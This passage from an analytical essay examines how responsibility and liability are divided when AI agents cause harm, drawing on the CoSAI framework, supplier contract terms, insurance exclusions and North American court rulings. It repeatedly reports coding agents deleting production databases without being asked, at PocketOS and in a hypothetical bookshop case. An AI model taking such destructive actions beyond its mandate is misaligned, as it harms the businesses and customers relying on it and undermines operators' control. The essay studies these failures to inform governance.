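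|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the work, using information from the system | Search | User or organisation |
| 1 | Starts each action | Code completion | User or organisation |
| 2 | Approves the agent's plan | Document drafting | Application developer |
| 3 | Watches while the agent works within guardrails | Automated testing | Application developer |
| 4 | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agentic provider |
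| 5 | Reviews the work afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agentic provider |

At levels 0 and 1, the developer must still give users an interface that lets them make informed decisions. At levels 2 and 3, the developer must make the approval step or the guardrails work, using monitoring tools from the agentic provider. Even at levels 4 and 5, the organisation using the agent remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when a person must step in. CoSAI also asks for more evidence as autonomy rises. Organisations should test how people override an agent every quarter at levels 2 and 3, and test its kill switch monthly or after each deployment at levels 4 and 5.

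The reasoning behind the shift is sound, because a person who starts each action can usually see what it will do, while a person who reads a summary the next day could not have prevented a bad one. ISACA, an association for people who audit and govern IT, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the AI platform to the dealer and the customer to the driver, who is ultimately responsible for how the car is driven. This comparison suits an agent at level 1, but at level 5 the customer is more like a passenger who chose the destination.

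The levels measure an agent's independence, not how much damage it can do. An agent that asks before paying each supplier is at level 2 but could lose far more money than a level 4 agent that prepares scheduled reports.

A more serious problem is that users can often choose the level themselves. A coding agent that asks before every command is at about level 2, but moves to level 3 or 4 if the user turns those requests off. That shifts accountability towards the companies that built the agent, even though the user removed the safeguard. Adversa AI's review of destructive incidents suggests that this is common. CoSAI could avoid the problem by basing accountability on the level the developer recommended and holding users accountable for exceeding it.

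A month later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) took a different approach. It extends a catalogue of 247 control objectives, divided among five roles, to agents. It also introduces an "Agent Owner", which has ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and cannot delegate it. The owner's accountability therefore doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more independent. A customer with a complaint would find this model easier to apply, because there is always one party to contact. But the owner may have to answer for design decisions it could neither see nor change.

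### "Shared accountability" at the top of the scale

CoSAI writes that for the most independent agents, those at levels 4 and 5, the agentic provider "assumes shared accountability with the application developer" for the agent's behaviour. This conflicts with its rule of one accountable party, and these agents' failures are probably the hardest to trace.

One way to reconcile the two is to divide the behaviour into smaller components, as CoSAI does for an agent that negotiates contracts with a financial firm's suppliers. The agentic provider is responsible for the orchestration engine, the application developer for the guardrails on what the agent may agree to, and the firm for its business rules. CoSAI then imagines the agent accepting terms it had no authority to accept. It says the firm should have settled who would be accountable for that failure before deploying the agent, but doesn't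 say who that should be. For level 5, the framework similarly advises organisations to require contract clauses that make agentic providers accountable for the outcomes of the agent's decisions.

Sharing responsibility isn't obviously a mistake here. Two accountable companies might each assume the other is checking, but they might also both check. If each independently catches 90 per cent of dangerous commands, only one in 100 gets past both. If one company stops checking because the other is accountable, one in ten gets through. CoSAI tries to combine a single owner with additional checks by giving other parties supporting duties, but a company has less reason to spend money on a duty that somebody else answers for.

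### Testing the framework on an over-broad token

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that overly broad roles can lead to unintended deletions and gaps in the audit record. Suppose the bookshop buys a coding agent as a finished product. While fixing a bug, the agent finds a token that covers the shop's whole hosting account and uses it to delete the order database. The framework assigns most, but not all, of the relevant duties.

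| Duty | Who has it under the framework | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Make drastic choices by the model rarer, and document its limits | Model provider | How rare is rare enough |
| Block or question a dangerous tool call | Agentic provider has primary responsibility; application developer is accountable for the application's safety systems | Who answers if these are different companies |
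| Keep the token narrow and out of the agent's reach | The shop is accountable; platform provider is responsible for access management | Whether the shop could tell how much the token allowed |
| Offer narrow tokens | AI platform provider | Whether the database's host counts as one |
| Let a person stop the agent | The shop is accountable; application developer builds the mechanism | Whether anyone could react in time |
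| Delay deletions and keep backups | Nobody by name | Everything |
| Check that the parts are safe together | The shop's governance staff, by implication | How the shop could inspect its suppliers' products |

The framework's most important gap is that it divides up the AI system, so it can miss precautions that a host outside that system could take. CoSAI defines an AI platform provider as a company that supplies infrastructure and services for hosting, training or running AI models. The bookshop's host only stores a database, so it isn't part of the AI system, but the agent can still reach it with a token. At PocketOS, such a host was probably the cheapest cost avoider.

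Being able to stop the agent would be of limited help. CoSAI's sample table of interventions allows ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation, and the agent deleted the PocketOS volume in nine. A person can interrupt a long series of mistakes, but a single destructive command has to be blocked beforehand or undone afterwards.

The CoSAI framework improves on the cloud division in one respect, because it also gives the supplier of the coding agent duties concerning tool calls. Under the cloud tables, the shop would be responsible for the token, and the analysis might end there. Under CoSAI, the shop could ask the supplier why its agent ran an unrequested deletion without confirmation.

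### Failures between components

The main objection to one owner per component is that many failures arise from a combination of components. In the bookshop's earlier test, most failures happened only when a careless model was combined with loose permissions. The model provider and the shop could each defend its own component fairly well, and those failures would still have no owner.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) itself describes failures of this type in *Who's Minding the Agent*, whose list of threats includes two agents that together do something neither could do alone, and chains of delegation that break. Microsoft likewise advises engineers to consider each component and how the components work together.

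One possible answer is to treat the connection between two components as a component with its own owner. The shop could write down who must check that the coding agent cannot reach any token that can delete data. But the number of connections grows quickly, and seven components already have 21 possible pairs, not counting failures that need three components at once. A business would therefore have to assign owners only to the few connections that could lead to serious harm.

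In CoSAI's framework, the deployer's governance staff are responsible for the remaining connections and must "assign accountability across all AI system layers". The framework's implementation guide recommends a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. A bank can set that up, but the bookshop may not have the six people it requires. The bookshop also needs information from its suppliers, and the framework is more helpful here because it lists the minimum evidence to ask for. A model provider should supply its documentation and the results of adversarial tests, and an agentic provider should describe how its agents behave and how to override them.

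### Answering for the whole failure

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) start from a different idea of responsibility. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. The agent would save her no time if she approved every message, but she could miss one that betrayed a confidence if she only reviewed general patterns. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, let the agent work, then inspect what it did and revise the rules.

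In return for this freedom, she has what they call strict moral answerability. She must answer to others, with reasons, for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions.

Baum and colleagues write mainly about the person who directs the agent, but their reasoning seems to apply to suppliers too, since suppliers have earlier chances to take precautions. If it does, several parties can each be fully answerable for one failure, because an explanation doesn't have to be divided into shares that add up to 100 per cent. A model provider then couldn't excuse itself by pointing to its Shapley share.

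Strict answerability is partly compatible with CoSAI's rule, which limits each component, but not each failure, to one accountable party. In CoSAI's prompt injection example, four parties answer for something. The two approaches diverge when every component worked as specified but the combination still did harm. Each owner could then report under CoSAI's framework that its part was in order, but strict answerability would still require each to explain why it had not foreseen the danger.

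Neither approach replaces the other. While the agent is still deleting orders, the shop needs to know which company to call. If all four companies are answerable for everything, each may wait for the others to act. Afterwards, the shop's customers deserve an explanation that covers more than one component. Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which places responsibility somewhere different. In the bookshop, a specification failure might be a missing rule against deletion, and an inspection failure might be that nobody read a log of earlier near misses.

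CoSAI's framework doesn't provide compensation. CoSAI states that the framework defines who is accountable and what evidence shows it, and that liability belongs to law, contracts and company policy. This separation is fair because a company can accept a duty under the framework without agreeing to pay for every failure of the component it is responsible for, and a court can still hold several companies liable for one loss.

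But CoSAI also leaves "remediation obligations" to law and contracts. In its prompt injection example, it promised to identify who owns each repair, but a named owner doesn't have to make the repair unless a law or contract requires it. CoSAI therefore tells organisations to write the division of duties into their suppliers' contracts, and allows about a month for this. That may be realistic for a large company with lawyers and bargaining power, but the bookshop will more likely have to accept its suppliers' standard terms.

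## The contracts behind one agent

The bookshop's contracts with its suppliers, which use their standard terms, mostly determine who pays. Suppose the shop builds its agent with Anthropic's model, the coding tool Cursor, the LangChain library and a database hosted on Railway. It then has three paid contracts and one open-source licence, and all four leave the shop with nearly the whole loss if the agent deletes the shop's orders.

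### What each supplier promises

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of 23 November 2026, cover businesses that use its models. A shop using OpenAI's models instead would accept a business agreement dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The shop would also accept OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November.

Companies can sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* for Cursor. By 4 December 2026, the agreement used the product's new name, Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change four days earlier in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) is dated 29 January. LangChain publishes its library under the MIT licence, a short standard text with no version number.

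An indemnity, in the table below, is a supplier's promise to defend a customer against an outsider's claim and pay any judgment.

| Supplier | Who answers for what the agent does | What the supplier warrants | Indemnity | Cap on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer evaluates outputs and answers for all activity under its account | Nothing about accuracy or behaviour | Intellectual property claims | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
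| OpenAI | The customer, for the actions of OpenAI's own agent features | Nothing for beta services | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees |
| Anysphere | The customer, including for code that runs without review | Cursor works substantially as documented | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees |
| Railway | The customer, for all uses of the service and for backups | No knowingly harmful code | US intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees |
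| LangChain | The user | Nothing | None | No liability at all |

Anthropic's business terms concern "Outputs", meaning the model's responses. A tool call is also a response, so the shop has to judge whether it is appropriate before using it. An employee can realistically do this when reading a chatbot's answer, but an agent usually acts on an output before anyone has seen it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) explicitly make individual users responsible for the model's "Actions". The business terms have no such clause, so the shop's responsibility for a deletion rests on their more general wording.

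OpenAI states more directly that customers are responsible for what its "dots and related agentic features" do on their behalf, and for setting limits and reviewing the actions. This clause covers OpenAI's own agent products, but perhaps not an agent the shop builds on OpenAI's models. Hosts have also started to address agents. In *Updates to legal terms*, the hosting company Vercel tells customers it has clarified "shared responsibility" for actions by AI tools, including other companies' tools that a customer has connected.

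Cursor's terms have placed more risk on users over time. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Anysphere added a term making users bear all the risks of using its suggestions. Under the current business agreement, a customer who turns on automatic code execution also accepts the risk of outages and lost data, but only if Anysphere has clearly labelled the feature. If Cursor ran a command in plan mode, as Crane says it did at PocketOS, the customer had chosen a mode that was not supposed to execute code automatically.

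Such a customer could also rely on Anysphere's warranty that the product works substantially as documented. Such warranties are unusual. State of AI, a website that repeats figures from the contract-analysis firm TermScout, reports that 17 per cent of AI contracts had one in March 2025 and that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability. The site's figures should be read with some caution, because the cap it lists for Anthropic doesn't match the company's current business terms.

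None of the indemnities covers damage caused by an agent. Even for intellectual property, Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its service with other companies' technology, as an agent does.

The shop may also have to indemnify its suppliers. Railway requires each customer to cover its losses from third-party claims that result from the customer's negligence. If the shop had left a powerful token in an ordinary file and its own customers sued Railway over the deletion, the shop could have to cover Railway's losses.

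A business that uses Claude only inside Cursor may have no contract with Anthropic for that use. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, disclaims warranties on behalf of both itself and its "Key Technology Providers", the companies that supply its models and hosting. A business can also buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, but Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for those platforms, so the business would also need to read the cloud company's terms.

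### A loss of $250,000

Suppose the agent's mistake costs the shop $250,000, and the shop has paid Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway $200 a month each for at least a year. Each supplier's cap is $2,400, so the most it could recover is:

3 × 12 × $200 = $7,200

That is less than 3 per cent of the loss. The shop can recover nothing more under LangChain's licence. It bears the other $242,800 and still owes books or refunds to its customers, who never agreed to any of these caps.

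Several details could reduce the $7,200. The caps depend on fees already paid, so a shop that had used all three services for only three months could recover at most $1,800. A customer who pays Anysphere $200 a month may well be on its self-serve plan instead of the business agreement. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as they stood on 1 September 2026, set the cap at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, which would lower the total for the three suppliers to $6,000. Railway has separate terms for smaller plans, and its *Terms of Service* also cap damages.

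The limits are lower still for beta services, the trial versions in which companies often release new features. Anthropic limits its liability for them to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for them, according to the wording that ConductAtlas reproduces.

The exclusions matter even more than the caps, because they remove whole categories of loss before anyone applies a cap. Suppose the $250,000 consists of $90,000 in lost profits, $100,000 spent on rebuilding records and $60,000 in compensation to customers:

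- **Lost profits.** All three suppliers exclude them.
- **Rebuilding the records.** Railway excludes the loss and recovery of data, and Anysphere excludes loss of data "whether direct or indirect". Anthropic lists lost data as an example of indirect damage, so the shop could argue that the cost of replacing deleted records is a direct loss and still recoverable.
- **Compensation to customers.** The suppliers would probably call this an indirect loss, which all three exclude, and the shop would have to persuade a court or arbitrator otherwise.

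The shop's best hope may therefore be $2,400 from Anthropic. To get it, the shop would have to show that Anthropic broke a promise or was negligent, which is difficult when Anthropic supplies the model "as is".

The shop would also need three separate proceedings, and the legal fees would soon exceed $7,200. Disputes with Anthropic go to arbitration, in San Francisco for American customers and in Dublin for European ones. Claims against Anysphere belong in two Texas counties, and claims against Railway belong in the San Francisco courts. In each proceeding, the supplier could blame the two companies that were not parties to it.

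### When the caps don't apply

All three suppliers lift their liability caps for indemnities, but those indemnities cover intellectual property and wouldn't help with a deleted database. Anysphere and Railway also make exceptions for wilful misconduct and gross negligence, as does OpenAI. Wilful misconduct requires intent by people at the company, so a deletion by the model would not qualify. Gross negligence usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care.

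A supplier that knew of a dangerous bug and left it in place for months might be grossly negligent. Crane says a Cursor employee acknowledged the plan mode bug four months before the PocketOS deletion. But gross negligence removes only the cap on Anysphere's liability. The contract would still exclude lost data, so Anysphere could owe nothing for the database unless a court refused to enforce that exclusion.

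Railway's exceptions remove both the cap and the exclusions, so a finding of gross negligence could make the whole $250,000 recoverable. Gross negligence would be hard to prove merely because an API deleted a volume immediately, since Railway warned in its guide that deletion was permanent.

Anthropic's limit on its liability makes no exception for gross negligence. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, and California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm. European law also restricts such limits.

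Courts might also read these terms less generously as agents become more independent. The law firm Bristows, in *Spotlight on agentic AI liability*, thinks terms telling customers not to rely on outputs are still enforceable when an agent regularly asks a person for approval. It considers the outcome unclear without those checkpoints, because courts are reluctant to interpret a contract in a way that makes a party's main obligation meaningless.

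### Are the terms fair?

The best argument for the caps is that full compensation is hard to price. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 customers who each pay $2,400 a year, and one in 1,000 loses $250,000 to an agent each year. Full compensation would cost $25 million a year, or about $21 a month per customer. If one in 100 had such a loss, it would cost $250 million, more than the supplier's annual revenue. Nobody yet has reliable figures for how often agents cause serious damage, so a supplier that offered full compensation would be guessing at the cost.

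Suppliers also know little about how much each customer could lose. Anthropic can't tell whether a prompt concerns a student's project or a company's only copy of its accounts, and it doesn't set the permissions on the customer's token. If a supplier charged everyone the same price and covered every loss in full, the student would subsidise the company. The shop knows what its records are worth and can keep a backup, so it makes sense for the shop to bear at least some of the loss.

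*Agentic AI*, published by the law firm Clifford Chance on 9 February 2026, makes the opposing case that the supplier largely controls whether an agent keeps to the permissions its customer has set, yet the customer bears the consequences when the agent exceeds them. The customer may not even have a right to the logs that would explain what happened. Clifford Chance lists a coding agent deleting a database among the losses that contracts typically exclude. Ten weeks after the paper was published, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database.

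This argument is stronger against Anysphere than against Anthropic. Anysphere's product, Cursor, runs the commands on the customer's machine, so Anysphere can build a confirmation step and make sure it works. Anthropic can make bad tool calls rarer but can't block one inside another company's product. Anysphere's clause on automatic execution is easier to defend than its exclusion of liability for lost data, because the customer chooses to turn off the confirmation step, whereas the exclusion applies even if Anysphere's own safeguard fails.

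Caps can also reduce a supplier's incentive to take precautions. In the earlier example of 2,000 shops, the maker of the orchestration layer could prevent about 20 mistaken deletions a year with a $30,000 confirmation step. If every shop paid $200 a month, those deletions would cost the maker up to $48,000 under a cap of 12 months' fees, so the step would still be worth adding. A cap of six months' fees would reduce this to $24,000, less than the step costs, and an exclusion for lost data would reduce it to zero.

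Suppliers have other reasons to prevent losses, though. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway began delaying deletions made through its API without a court order, presumably because customers who fear for their data move to another host. This commercial pressure works best when a failure becomes public, as Crane's did.

### What larger customers negotiate

Clifford Chance thinks customers with valuable or custom-built deployments may get AI-specific warranties, wider indemnities, higher liability caps and the right to audit the agent. Customers who buy an off-the-shelf tool may not have that option. The firm acknowledges a trade-off between a product's price and a fair division of liability.

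Other law firms recommend more practical clauses:

- Bristows suggests in *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* that the parties define which actions are within the agent's scope, where it needs approval and how quickly the customer can suspend it.
- Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* recommends requiring the supplier to keep logs of the agent's actions in a form the customer can understand.
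- Lander & Rogers, citing PocketOS, recommends acceptance tests designed for AI.

These are lawyers' recommendations to potential clients, so they are weak evidence of what suppliers actually accept.

Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) proposes adapting outsourcing contracts for suppliers that do the work with AI agents. When a company outsources its payroll or customer service to another firm's staff, the contract normally defines the service and allocates liability for failures. Adapting these terms suits a supplier that sells finished work, such as processed insurance claims, because the supplier chooses the model, the tools and the checks. The terms fit Cursor less well, since the customer decides what Cursor works on and what it can access.

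Large AI companies negotiate individual contracts with one another. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners, and that its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. That clause protected OpenAI, but a business that had built its work around OpenAI's models in Cursor could lose access to them under a contract it had never seen.

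Higher caps would do little for the bookshop if they were still multiples of its fees. Ten times its annual fees would be only $24,000 per supplier. A company that spent $50,000 a month with each supplier would already have a cap of $600,000 under the ordinary 12-month clause, and the bargaining power to ask for more.

### Insurance

A deployer that can't recover a loss from its suppliers may not be insured against it either. According to State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, Hamilton Insurance Group has an exclusion for professional liability policies, which cover businesses against claims about their work. The exclusion removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" generative AI.

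That wording is much broader than the but-for test. If an agent requested a harmless change and a fault at the host turned it into a deletion, the claim would still involve AI, however small the agent's part in the loss. A business with this exclusion would have a strong reason to call an accident "user error", as Amazon did after the Kiro outage. But that might not help, because the insurer would only need to show that AI was involved.

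One insurer's exclusion doesn't show what most insurers do. Professional liability cover would do little for the shop's own costs, such as rebuilding its records. Those would more likely fall under a cyber or property policy, which may cover attacks by outsiders but not mistakes by software the business authorised. Before relying on such a policy, the shop should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a deletion by the shop's own agent, using a valid token and with no attacker involved.

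## Court rulings in North America on deployers, vendors and component makers

The liability caps and exclusions in the bookshop's contracts don't bind outsiders. A customer whose books never arrive, or a job applicant rejected by the shop's software, may be able to sue any of the shop's suppliers. Three North American disputes, against a deployer, a software vendor and an alleged component supplier, show how far such claims can extend.

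Only the claim against the deployer ended in an order to pay. In the other two cases, the judges found the claims plausible enough to continue but did not decide liability. The systems also differed from the agents at PocketOS and Amazon. Two were chatbots that only wrote answers, so they were not agents in the technical sense. The third allegedly rejected job applicants without human help, but the ruling describes machine learning in general, not a language model choosing actions.

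### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The site's chatbot wrote that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already flown. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused a refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

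Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The phrase is Rivers's description of the argument, but it became famous as Air Canada's own. For example, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reproduces a BBC article that attributes it to the airline.

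The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this and lost money. Rivers found that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. (Two addition errors in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

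The Air Canada chatbot ruling was a final decision on the claim, but it is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal scholars, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and nobody asked who had supplied it. The airline also cited its contract terms without producing them, so a deployer that produced its terms might have a stronger defence.

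The result still seems right. Moffatt dealt only with Air Canada, which could read and correct what its chatbot told customers. If the bookshop's agent wrongly promised a refund, the shop would be in much the same position, even if its supplier was also at fault.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers that use its software to collect and screen job applications, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was turned down for every one. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

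Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it was a software vendor and so laws on discrimination by employers didn't cover it. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they plausibly support a legal claim.

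Judge Rita Lin relied on the wording of the federal laws, which define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here is the legal term for a person or company that acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. Employers had allegedly delegated to Workday one of their traditional functions, deciding which applicants to reject or advance. Lin found nothing in the laws that treats delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

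She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the choice. Nor is an email provider responsible for a rejection just because it delivers the message. Workday's tools allegedly went beyond applying the employers' criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

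Lin was also concerned about a gap in the law. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they wouldn't have discriminated on purpose. If the law didn't cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Workday won part of the motion. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. The main surviving claim was disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others.

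The ruling depends on a definition in employment law, so it is less useful for a deleted database. Even for hiring, it leaves the model provider's position unclear, because Lin did not have to decide between a product's maker and its supplier. Suppose the bookshop buys a recruitment product built on Claude and lets it choose whom to interview. The shop has delegated the choice to the product's maker, which sold it for that purpose. Anthropic might not know that its model was screening applicants, so it looks more like the spreadsheet company, although its model does the ranking.

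### What has happened to Mobley's case since

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Workday could challenge the group after the two sides exchanged evidence. In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as HR Dive (2026) reports.

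In June the judge allowed further claims under California law, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she kept a claim about indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications.

More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

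Here the problem of many hands serves as a defence against a group claim. If the results depend mostly on each employer's settings, the court may have to examine the employers one by one, which few rejected applicants could afford. In 2024, Lin thought it plausible that a common component was to blame, because so many different employers had rejected Mobley. The plaintiffs now need evidence that it was. The hearing on the wider classes is set for March 2027, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

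### Google and the component-maker rule

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, in April 2023. He became attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it for safety reasons. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire the founders. Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app, and that the complaint did not identify any Google component in it.

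In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the component-maker rule, under which a company that supplies a part can be liable for harm from the finished product. There are two ways to establish this:

- The part was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

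The court found that Garcia's allegations, taken together, supported a claim of substantial participation by Google. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, that the underlying model had begun at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computer chips. The court held that it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had published.

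The argument about chips is the least convincing part, because a product can depend on a supplier that has no say in its design, as Character.AI presumably depended on its electricity supplier. The court cited an earlier case in which even designing car seats together with the car's manufacturer did not count as substantial participation. The allegations about Google's technology and its close relationship with the founders therefore matter more. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes an app developed inside Google, spun out and then partly brought back, a history that few model providers share with their customers.

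A separate claim, that Google aided and abetted the app's maker, also survived. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models, which the court thought could support an inference that Google knew of the wrongdoing. The court also distinguished the services Google allegedly tailored to Character Technologies from ordinary services that anyone can use. That distinction should help a host such as Railway, which sells much the same service to all its customers.

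All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. The court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Garcia's lawyer called the ruling on Google historic, while Google denied that it created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

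The court had not tested that denial, because it had to accept Garcia's allegations when ruling on the motion. A ruling like this may not reach a higher court quickly, because a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

### A general-purpose model inside someone else's agent

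If the bookshop's agent deletes paid orders, a customer who wants to hold the model provider responsible could allege negligence or a defective product.

Under the usual test for negligence, the defendant must have had a duty to take care, broken it, and thereby caused the injury (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). In Garcia's case, the Florida court found a duty because the defendants had allegedly released an app with foreseeable risks that they were in a position to control. After so many reported deletions, a model provider would struggle to argue that another was unforeseeable. It has a better argument that it lacked control, since the shop and the maker of the orchestration layer decide what the agent may do. The customer would still have to identify something a careful provider would have done differently.

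Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but the customer must show that a product was defective. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, whereas the EU has settled the question by legislation. The Florida court treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. An agent's deletion command may fit this approach better than a chatbot's conversation, because the harm comes from its effect on a database rather than from someone's reaction to its words.

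It is harder to tell whether the model was defective or merely unsuited to the job. A model that drafts emails well isn't necessarily defective because it manages databases poorly. Comparisons like the swap experiments could help distinguish the two. The table uses invented rates of unrequested deletions per 1,000 tasks.

| Result of testing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 30 in the bookshop's agent, but 1 when the same model runs in other agents | The model and this agent are a bad match, so the model alone is probably not defective |
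| 30 in every agent with this model, but 1 with rival models | The model is probably defective, since safer designs exist |
| 30 in every agent with every model | No current model is suited to this work without a check on deletions |

The last result would make a defect hard to prove. According to the law firm FKKS, courts judging a design will probably ask whether a safer alternative was feasible, and with that result no provider would have one. The fault would more likely lie with whoever let a model delete records without approval. Even the middle result isn't conclusive, because the provider might say it never intended the model for such work. That defence would fail if the provider had advertised the model for running databases unattended.

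Under the component-maker rule, a provider's liability may also depend on how closely it worked with its customer. A provider that gives everyone the same model through the same interface has probably not participated in designing the shop's agent. If its engineers helped write the agent's prompts and choose its tools, its role is closer to the one Garcia alleged Google played. Providers might therefore try to limit their legal risk by refusing to help customers use their models safely. The car-seat case weakens that incentive because it suggests that ordinary collaboration isn't enough to make a component maker liable.

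A customer or deployer could also claim that the provider failed to warn of the danger. The Florida court noted that such a claim fails if the claimant didn't read the warning that came with the product or already knew of the risk. A deployer that had read LangChain's advice to expect an agent to use every permission it has would find it hard to argue that it didn't know the risk, but the shop's customers would never have seen that advice.

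American courts often refuse negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses, particularly between businesses that could have dealt with the risk by contract. Unlike Garcia, who lost her son, the bookshop lost records and sales. It would have to persuade a court that deleted data counts as damaged property, or rely on the contracts that exclude most of its loss.

### A ruling on a shopping agent

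In March 2026, a federal court in California considered a system that was clearly an agent, Perplexity's Comet, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request, browsed products and bought things. According to FKKS, the court temporarily barred Comet from doing this because Amazon was likely to win under laws against unauthorised computer access. The agent had "the Amazon user's permission" but not Amazon's. The case then went to a federal appeals court.

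The injunction is also provisional, and Amazon was not complaining about deleted data. But the court's reasoning could affect who is responsible for an agent's access. Under it, a deployer or user who hands over a valid login may still be unable to authorise the agent's maker to use it on someone else's service. If the appeals court agrees, hosts could exclude agents by stating clearly that they are not welcome. FKKS worries that large platforms would do this to protect their own business, which seems a fair concern when the platform also sells a shopping assistant.

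### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The bill probably changed the outcome of few cases. The Senate committee found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with this argument, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt as its example. Claimants must still prove every part of their case. TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would make companies liable for any harm associated with AI, but the Assembly committee replied that the bill doesn't impose strict liability or change the grounds for a claim.

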